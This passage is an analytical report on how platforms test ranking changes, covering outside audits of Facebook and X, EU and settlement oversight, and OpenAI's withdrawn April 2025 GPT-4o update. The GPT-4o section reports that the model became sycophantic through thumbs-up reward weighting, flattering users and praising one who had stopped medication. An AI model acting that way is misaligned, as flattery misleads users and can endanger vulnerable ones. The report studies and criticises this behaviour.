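Facebook's executives can defend many of these decisions as ordinary trade-offs. People open an app because they expect to get something from it, so if a change leads them to open it less, it may have made the app worse for them. A safety team that ignores every fall in sessions could end up with a harmless feed that people don't want to use. Kaplan also called some attempts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic".

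Project Daisy offers some support for this view. One person in Instagram's research said they would scroll past a meme unless it had about 100,000 likes, in which case they might read it. Hiding the count took away useful information. But sessions could also have fallen because people stopped returning to compare their likes with their friends', which they may not miss.

To tell these apart, the company could give people each version for a month and ask which they want to keep. It should require a choice, because if it only left a switch in the settings, the result would mostly reflect who looks at settings. It could also offer people money to give up each version for a month, as Collis and colleagues did to measure the cost of advertisements. If the price people ask stays the same while sessions fall, users have probably lost little.

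The team should also find out which accounts had fewer sessions. A 0.3% fall could mean that everyone opens the app slightly less, or that a few very active accounts have stopped using it. If those accounts belong to bots, no user has lost anything. Some losses are temporary, as with YouTube's watch time, and some expected losses never happen, as when Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight in ranking.

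Even a real loss to users doesn't settle the launch decision, because session counts leave out harm to everyone else. A man may enjoy reading a false rumour about his neighbours and come back for more, while the rumour harms the neighbours. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that in September 2018, managers of the News Feed team told employees that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". Under that policy, a reviewer could accept that a post was bad for the world and still see no reason to demote it.

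The trade-off defence is strongest for Daisy among adults, who lost a useful signal and gained little. It is weaker for teenagers, who were the reason for the project and showed no detectable fall in sessions or time spent. Instagram could have hidden like counts by default for them alone. For downstream MSI, the defence would need evidence that users valued what they lost, which a fall in MSI couldn't provide. If the former employees are right about the 2017 redesign, reviewers were protecting the company from political trouble, so the defence doesn't apply there.

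## Checks by academics, regulators and auditors

Companies rarely publish the test results behind a launch decision, so outsiders who doubt a forecast have to collect their own evidence. They can record feeds, create test accounts, or reorder posts after the platform has sent them to a user's browser, but they can't change the ranking score. Occasionally a company lets them run an experiment inside the platform.

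| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Browser extension that records feeds | What real users get under two rankings | Misses phone apps, and only volunteers install it |
| Browser extension that reorders feeds | How another ranking affects those users | Has few posts to choose from |
| Test accounts | How the ranking treats accounts with known behaviour | Has no real opinions or habits to measure |
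| Experiment run with the platform | Effects on large random groups | The company helps choose the questions and controls the feed |
| Before-and-after study | Changes that reach everyone, including creators | Other events can cause the same change |

### What Twitter's algorithm added

A feed ranked by predicted engagement is a good product only if people want more of what they react to. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first 10 tweets the algorithm would have shown and the 10 latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order.

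| Share of political tweets | Newest first | Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations would move a typical tweet from the middle of the ratings to about the 43rd percentile.

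In the last two rows of the table, Twitter's algorithm showed people more tweets from the other side, and reading the tweets it selected left them with a lower opinion of that side. These results are evidence against the common claim that such algorithms hide opposing views.

The researchers also reordered each person's 20 or so tweets by what the person said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other side. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets kept users as satisfied and narrowed the range of views less. A platform has thousands of tweets to choose from, so it might find more civil tweets from the other side than the researchers could.

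Test accounts allow this kind of comparison on a larger scale. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes 1,120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US election, compared with the three Facebook used in 2019. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the algorithmic feed, a relative increase of 39% (confidence interval 14% to 70%).

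Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the algorithmic feed, while the frequency of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. The increase was similar for different types of account, which suggests that X's algorithm promoted right-leaning posts in general, not just to conservatives. The audit can't show whether such a feed changes anyone's mind.

### Meta's experiments in the 2020 election

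Meta worked with 17 outside academics on studies during the 2020 US election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. In three experiments, consenting users got a different feed for about three months while a control group kept the usual one.

| Change | What happened to feeds and use | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds | None detected |
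| No reshared posts | People saw less political news and spent about 5% less time on Facebook | None detected |
| A third less content from politically like-minded sources | People saw less uncivil content and misinformation | None detected |

The third experiment found no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party. The first also found no change in voting or knowledge of the news. Users who lost the ranked feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them may have swapped one ranking algorithm for another.

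These results are among the strongest evidence against the claim that ranking drives political hostility, because the changes to people's feeds were large and the researchers chose in advance which outcomes to measure. Showing people a third less content from their own side made no measurable difference, which critics who believe that such content on Facebook divides people need to explain.

The researchers suggested several explanations. Three months may have been too short, and people are hard to persuade during a presidential campaign. Politics also takes up little of most feeds. In late 2020, posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook. Users with the chronological feed also still read posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, so the experiment had the same interference problem as any test on individual users.

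Averages could also hide an effect on the few people who see a lot of misinformation. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, tested this with another experiment from the same project. They cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% for several months. Most users had seen little from these sources before the experiment. The cut had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among the small group who had seen a great deal.

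This makes it hard to argue that less misinformation in the feed would have changed many Americans' views during that election. The experiments don't show whether years of exposure had already shaped the views of the heaviest readers, and they don't cover the other harms that Facebook's staff measured, such as bullying on Instagram or calls for violence in Ethiopia.

Meta's role in the project is a further reason for caution. Michael Wagner, an academic who monitored the collaboration, called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Outside academics could interpret the data freely, but they relied on Meta to tell them what data existed and which changes to the feed were possible.

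### The feed changed during the experiment

Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a more specific problem in *Science*, which had published the chronological-feed experiment by Guess and colleagues. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the start of November, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" changes to Facebook's feed to reduce untrustworthy news around the election. These changes affected more than half of the experiment, but the paper by Guess and colleagues didn't make this clear. Bagchi's team calculated that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook’s Algorithm and Election Misinformation*.

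The control group was therefore using a version of the ranked feed that contained unusually little untrustworthy content. Readers who learned that the ranked feed showed less of this content than a chronological feed could easily conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm filtered it out well. Facebook went back to promoting more of this content in March 2021.

As a rough calculation, suppose the ranked feed with the emergency changes showed people 100 untrustworthy posts and the chronological feed showed them 167. If the changes had cut the number by 24%, the normal ranked feed would have shown about 132. The chronological feed would then have shown 27% more untrustworthy posts than the ranked feed, instead of 67% more. The emergency changes would have had to cut untrustworthy posts by 40% to account for the whole difference. This calculation assumes that the changes didn't affect the chronological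 feed, and it treats two slightly different measures of misinformation as the same.

Guess and colleagues can defend their comparison by pointing out that users were assigned at random and both groups went through the same election in the same weeks. The emergency changes don't make that comparison invalid, but they change what it compares. The objection is weaker against the finding on attitudes, because a normal ranked feed would probably have been closer to the chronological one in its share of untrustworthy posts. It could still have differed in other ways that affect attitudes.

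The researchers had more than five weeks of data from before November. Comparing the two feeds in those weeks alone would show how much the emergency changes affected the result on untrustworthy content.

Guess and colleagues wrote that Meta had no right to approve the paper before publication. That stops a company from suppressing a result it dislikes, but the company can still change the feed during the study. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that if a company knows what researchers plan to measure, it could use such a change to improve its image. They didn't show that Meta had done this, and Meta had another obvious reason to change the feed in November 2020. A dated list of ranking changes, published with the study, would have let readers judge the effect.

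### Turning X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people lose a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people get one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks. They didn't need the company's help because X let its users choose between the two feeds.

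Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't change.

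Among the 3,759 people who began on the algorithmic feed, however, those who switched it off didn't move back towards liberal views. This group was three times as large, so the study would very probably have detected an equal shift in the opposite direction.

The accounts people followed help explain the difference. News outlets wrote 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, which showed more posts by political activists. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow conservative activists. Those who switched it off kept following the same accounts as before, so they kept seeing those accounts' posts.

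This may explain why Meta's experiments found no effect on attitudes. Facebook's 2018 test without ranking had a similar limit. Its users had built their friend lists while ranking was on, so turning it off was a poor test of what introducing it had done.

The explanation isn't certain. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently from people who leave the default on, and adjusting for age, education and similar traits can't rule this out. X's algorithm in 2023 also differed from Facebook's in 2020. As Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, X could have changed its ranking during the study without their knowledge, which is the problem Bagchi found at Meta.

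*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) presents estimates suggesting that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate as a whole less segregated. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' finding of no change in individuals' hostility, since people can end up in more mixed conversations without liking their opponents any better. The analysis also found that a chronological feed raised engagement in about a third of the months studied and lowered it in the rest, so a company or an academic who tests for only one month could get the direction of the effect wrong.

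### New rankings that X didn't write

Switching a feed from engagement ranking to chronological order changes almost everything in it at once. A browser extension can make a narrower change. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one on X to move political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. A language model checked each political post for these attitudes.

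The experiment lasted ten days, starting with three days of measurements on the normal feed. For the next seven days, the extension pushed flagged posts down for some users and added more of them for others. Afterwards, 1,256 people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 | −2.5 |
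| 95% confidence interval | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using X, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Either result alone would be weak, since both intervals nearly reach zero, but together they are more convincing because the two groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so most of them probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The differences in anger had disappeared by the final survey.

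Another possible reason for the difference from Meta's results is that the participants saw much more politics than most people see on Facebook. About 32% of the posts they viewed concerned political or social issues, and about a tenth of their feed consisted of flagged posts. The same change would remove fewer posts from a typical Facebook feed.

The extension had no measurable effect on sessions, time spent or the rates at which people liked and reshared posts. But the study was too small to rule out a 0.2% fall in sessions, which can be enough for a company to reject a change.

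*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative raised compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and another did the same and lowered insults and outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to appeal to both parties and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from credible outlets. Three of the five came from a peer-reviewed competition.

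Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's average growth of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The effect is small, but the extension could only change feeds in the browser, not on phones.

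The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If none of the alternatives had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of three or more significant results would be about 1%. So the alternatives probably had some effect, though any one of the three results could still be due to chance.

On the other two measures, people reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms, and their time spent changed little. They spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, but 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit. The paper's subtitle describes less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", but the quoted words are true only of X. These feeds would have failed a Facebook launch review that allowed no loss of time spent.

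Stray and colleagues expect that hostility would fall more if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, partly because creators would adapt. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, as publishers did with MSI. An extension used by a few thousand volunteers can't test how creators would respond.

### Nine years of reactions to the news

A before-and-after study can include creators' responses, because the change it studies reached everyone. From 2021, Meta reduced political content and news in Facebook's feed in several steps. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* follows 40 American news organisations through these steps, using 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion reactions from January 2016 to February 2025.

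Average reactions to a news post fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024. The much-discussed changes of 2018 and 2020 had far smaller effects. News organisations posted no less than before, and people didn't lose interest in news in general or leave Facebook. Outlets with poor reliability ratings lost the most. When Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news began to recover, most strongly for the poorly rated outlets. That recovery is good evidence that ranking caused the fall, because a slow loss of interest in news wouldn't have reversed when the policy ended.

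The size of the effect is less certain, because the policy may also have affected the comparison group. Reactions to posts by the 21 comparison pages, which don't publish news, rose by 78% in the same period. Subtracting that rise from the change for news gives a larger estimate of the loss. But if Facebook replaced news with posts from sports leagues and shops, the same policy caused both changes, and the subtraction counts part of the effect twice.

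Reactions are also a stand-in for views, which outsiders can't see. The study can't show whether the policy was good for users either. Unreliable outlets had been getting about three times as many reactions per post as reliable ones, so demoting all news pushed down a lot of bad material. It also pushed down reliable reporting, which demoting only the unreliable outlets would have avoided.

### Europe's duty to assess a feature before launch

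All these studies took place after a ranking had reached users. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires an earlier check from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess serious risks, for example to minors, elections or people's health, before releasing any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. They must also assess each year whether their services, including their ranking systems, create such risks.

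The European Commission applied the rule to TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok released in France and Spain in spring 2024. Its rewards programme gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and said it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended the programme two days later, and in August made a legally binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently. The Commission closed the case without deciding whether TikTok had broken the law.

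The Commission could move this fast because the missing assessment was a possible breach. Proving that the rewards caused compulsive use would have taken months, and the programme would have continued in the meantime. Even so, people were already earning points when the Commission asked for the assessment. The Act doesn't require a regulator's approval before launch, and the company initially decides whether a feature is critical enough to need an assessment.

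In January 2026 the Commission opened a case against X that partly concerned the same duty. People had used Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to make sexualised images of real women and children. The Commission was investigating, among other things, whether X had assessed Grok's functions and submitted a report before deploying them. It also extended an older investigation to X's ranking, including the planned switch to a system based on Grok.

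It is unclear how far the duty covers ordinary ranking changes. A change as large as MSI would almost certainly count as critical. Doubling the weight on replies probably wouldn't, even though a series of such changes could have the same effect over a year. The Act also doesn't require assessments to include an A/B test or specify how much harm is too much. A company could meet the duty with a careful forecast like Facebook's in 2018 and still miss the posts that succeed by making people angry.

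Another part of the Act may help outsiders more. It lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, and the detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of such data. An academic who obtained these results could compare the company's forecast with the company's own measurements. None of the methods in the table at the start of this section allows that comparison unless the company agrees.

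### Meta's auditor

In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general of US states and territories, less than ten days into the trial in Oakland. The company admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. A judge signed the agreement on 26 August, which gave Meta six months to make the required product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

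The changes include default limits on teenagers' daily and night-time use and an optional chronological feed. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default. Instagram tested hiding like counts in 2019 but then launched it only as an option.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices, will check whether Meta carries this out. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor can have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data, and internal documents and messages. This is far more access than any academic in this section had. The auditor can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The audits last five years, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches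 $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

The auditor has access to what it needs to evaluate the required changes, but no general right to inspect ranking experiments appears in the published accounts of the settlement. If Meta kept some teenagers on the old version to measure how much the changes reduced use, as TikTok did in its backtest, the auditor would have a strong case for seeing that experiment. An experiment on how much a comment should count in the main feed would probably fall outside the audit, even if it increased bullying among teenagers. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the settlement leaves engagement-based ranking in place and requires teenagers or their parents to opt in to the chronological feed.

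Whether a company has made a change is also easier to check than whether the change helps. The auditor could confirm that Instagram hides like counts from every teenager it has identified, but still not know whether those teenagers compare themselves with others any less. Béjar, who had testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement needed "effectiveness obligations", with harm "independently measured" from young people's own experience. Instagram's 2021 survey of bad experiences could be a starting point, if someone other than Meta chose the questions and ran it every year.

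The public may not see the audit results. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, welcomed the independent check but noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on the attorneys general to tell them if something was wrong, and academics couldn't compare the auditor's figures with their own.

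## A language-model case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies don't usually publish the results behind their launch decisions either. OpenAI made a partial exception in May 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before launch and explains why the company launched the update even though some of its testers had misgivings.

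### How thumbs up became part of the training

OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Each signal has a weight, as each predicted action does in a feed's ranking score.

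For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But someone who asks about a plan to open a café may well give praise a thumbs-up, and is unlikely to change that rating if the café fails a year later.

In an invented example, an answer's total score is its primary reward plus the feedback weight times its chance of a thumbs-up. Changing that weight can change which answer scores highest.

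| Answer to a weak business plan | Primary reward | Chance of thumbs-up | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 0.8 | 50% | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 90% | 0.87 | 1.23 |

At the higher weight, training favours praise, even though the primary reward still favours the honest answer. OpenAI believes something like this happened. It wrote that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

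The other changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the example, the honest answer scores 0.08 higher than the praise at the lower weight. If each of three changes cut that lead by 0.03, the honest answer would stay ahead after any two of them but fall behind after all three. A company therefore has to test the combined model for sycophancy even if each change passed on its own.

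The public evidence on the cause comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment, and from its staff. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the teams investigating the update blamed the excessive weight given to exchanges that users had liked. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a model designer at OpenAI also mentioned unintended effects of the system message, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation. User feedback was probably a major cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the problem it explains.

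### What each check found

OpenAI first ran the update through offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Like a platform's replay of old logs, these tests don't expose users to the new version, but they detect only the faults that someone has decided to score.

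A later experiment shows how much such scores can miss. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a newer OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy first, two were encouraged to different degrees to agree with the user, and one got no added instructions. All four answered 53% to 54% of the questions correctly on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, their final accuracy ranged from 9% to 82%.

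OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, although it had written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the pre-launch checks. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and a user who wants praise for a bad idea isn't malicious. Facebook's MSI formula had a similar gap for hostile comments.

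Experienced staff also talked to the new model for what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Like the Facebook employee who worried about angry faces before the MSI launch, they had noticed a real problem but had no measurement of it.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because a vague complaint about tone is hard to act on, but staff who suspect excessive praise can quickly test for it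 by writing a hundred bad business plans and counting how many the model endorses.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test on a small number of users. The company's usual measures are thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested a handful of candidate versions, including one known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A measure of how often people came back thus favoured the version with more of the unwanted behaviour, as sessions did in Facebook's "bad for the world" tests.

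The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups to see whether the model was better. YouTube had made the same mistake when it ranked videos to increase watch time and then used watch time to judge the ranking.

OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision overrode the testers' check, though no rule said that their doubts could stop a launch. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks.

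In OpenAI's defence, testers may dislike many harmless changes. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Only about 23% of the updates that worried them would be bad, so a company that blocked all of those updates would mostly block good ones. The testers' unease would still be a good reason to delay a launch for a few days and test for the fault they suspected.

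### Withdrawn within days

OpenAI began releasing the update, HH, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law quotes a more worrying exchange. A user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

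By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the version. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Facebook took more than two years to remove its boost for reshared civic and health posts.

OpenAI could act quickly partly because the fault was easy to see. One screenshot of an absurd answer is enough to embarrass a company, whereas a feed with somewhat more angry posts looks normal to each user. The complaints also revealed a problem that the A/B test had missed, since most people can like a version that gives a few users dangerous encouragement. OpenAI might have found such answers before launch by reading a few hundred conversations from the test group, with those users' permission.

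The rollback solved only part of the problem. It restored GG, a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG was presumably also the version that HH had to beat in the A/B test. If a company compares each model only with the previous one, sycophancy can increase gradually without any single comparison looking alarming. Five updates that each make flattery 5% more common raise it by 28% in total. The company would see the increase if it ran the same sycophancy test on every version, with a fixed limit.

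It is harder to say how much harm HH did. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. But HH was available for only about four days, so most of those conversations probably involved other versions.

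### Do people prefer answers that flatter them?

If users reliably prefer sycophantic answers, a preference test can't catch the fault, and a larger test only makes the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that whether users prefer a sycophantic model depends on what it is compared with.

People prefer agreement to condemnation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one of them, 800 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same source again. After the live conversations, those who had talked to the endorsing chatbot were 25% more convinced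 they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The experiment compared the agreeable chatbot with a harsh one. The preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), says the second chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A company comparing two versions of a chatbot would never offer that one. The experiment shows that agreement is attractive and can affect how people judge their own behaviour, but it doesn't show that users would choose a flattering chatbot over a fair one.

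In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to talk to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that challenged them, and one that stayed impartial. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the agreeable one. They would also have chosen it over the impartial one alone, so it would have won a side-by-side test between the two. People who chose the agreeable chatbot were more likely to say that it was easy to talk to and understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

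A longer test might not have changed the result. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either talked to one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or were in a group without one. The agreeable chatbot's users kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the other chatbots' users did. Clickbait and extra notifications eventually put people off, but flattery did not do so within the three weeks. The agreeable chatbot's users did end up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the impartial chatbot's users (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a difference that a test measuring only opinions of the chatbot would have missed.

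Flattery seems to lose its advantage when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot, which already agrees a lot. Naveed and Fain asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini.

| Version | Final accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) |
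|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | |
| No added instructions | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.52 |

The accuracy-first version was the least popular, possibly because of how it expressed disagreement. The other three did not differ significantly in satisfaction, although the strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers when pressed. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. It also measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate tasks, so it doesn't show that people knowingly prefer false answers. But a team that relied on these satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to reject the strongly sycophantic version.

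The best evidence on the other side is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. The gap was 59 points for a version the researchers had made more sycophantic. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

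Advice from the ordinary chatbot favoured people's initial views, but it still brought the choices of those leaning in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. More than 80% of 249 researchers had predicted that it would drive them further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect flattery discount it and still learn from the facts that come with it. If so, a sudden increase in flattery, which a model update can cause overnight, is more dangerous than a constant level, because users haven't learned to discount the extra flattery.

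These results are consistent if people like agreement only up to a point. A preference test could then reject a model that flatters far too much, but would favour a more sycophantic model over one that agreed less than people like. HH won its test against a predecessor that was probably already too sycophantic, so HH may still not have been too agreeable for most of its testers. Or they may have liked something else about it, such as its better memory. The test couldn't separate these explanations because the update changed several things at once.

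Data from real use point the same way as HH's results. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might lead people to false beliefs or make personal decisions for them. In feedback that users had submitted, conversations with moderate or severe signs received more thumbs-ups than average. People who send feedback may not be typical, and people discussing personal problems may be more generous with praise. Even so, thumbs-ups are the kind of signal OpenAI had added to GPT-4o's training, and here they favoured conversations that safety staff would want to discourage.

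Severe cases were also rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even if every user in them had pressed thumbs-down, the overall approval rate would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Time spent is no better as a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it analysed, a message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. These messages may not have caused the extra length, since attached users may both write them and talk for longer. But a team that counts long conversations as a success would rate these conversations highly whatever the cause.

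An A/B test can still help if it measures how a model affects users as well as whether they like it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones, even though people liked the endorsing answers more.

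### OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and A/B test results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

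OpenAI's promise about blocking launches addresses the decision that went wrong in April, but the company didn't say who could block a launch or how serious the testers' doubts would have to be. Giving volunteers early access may help if they describe what bothers them. If they only rate the answers, it repeats the A/B test with people who probably like ChatGPT more than most users do. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

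Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

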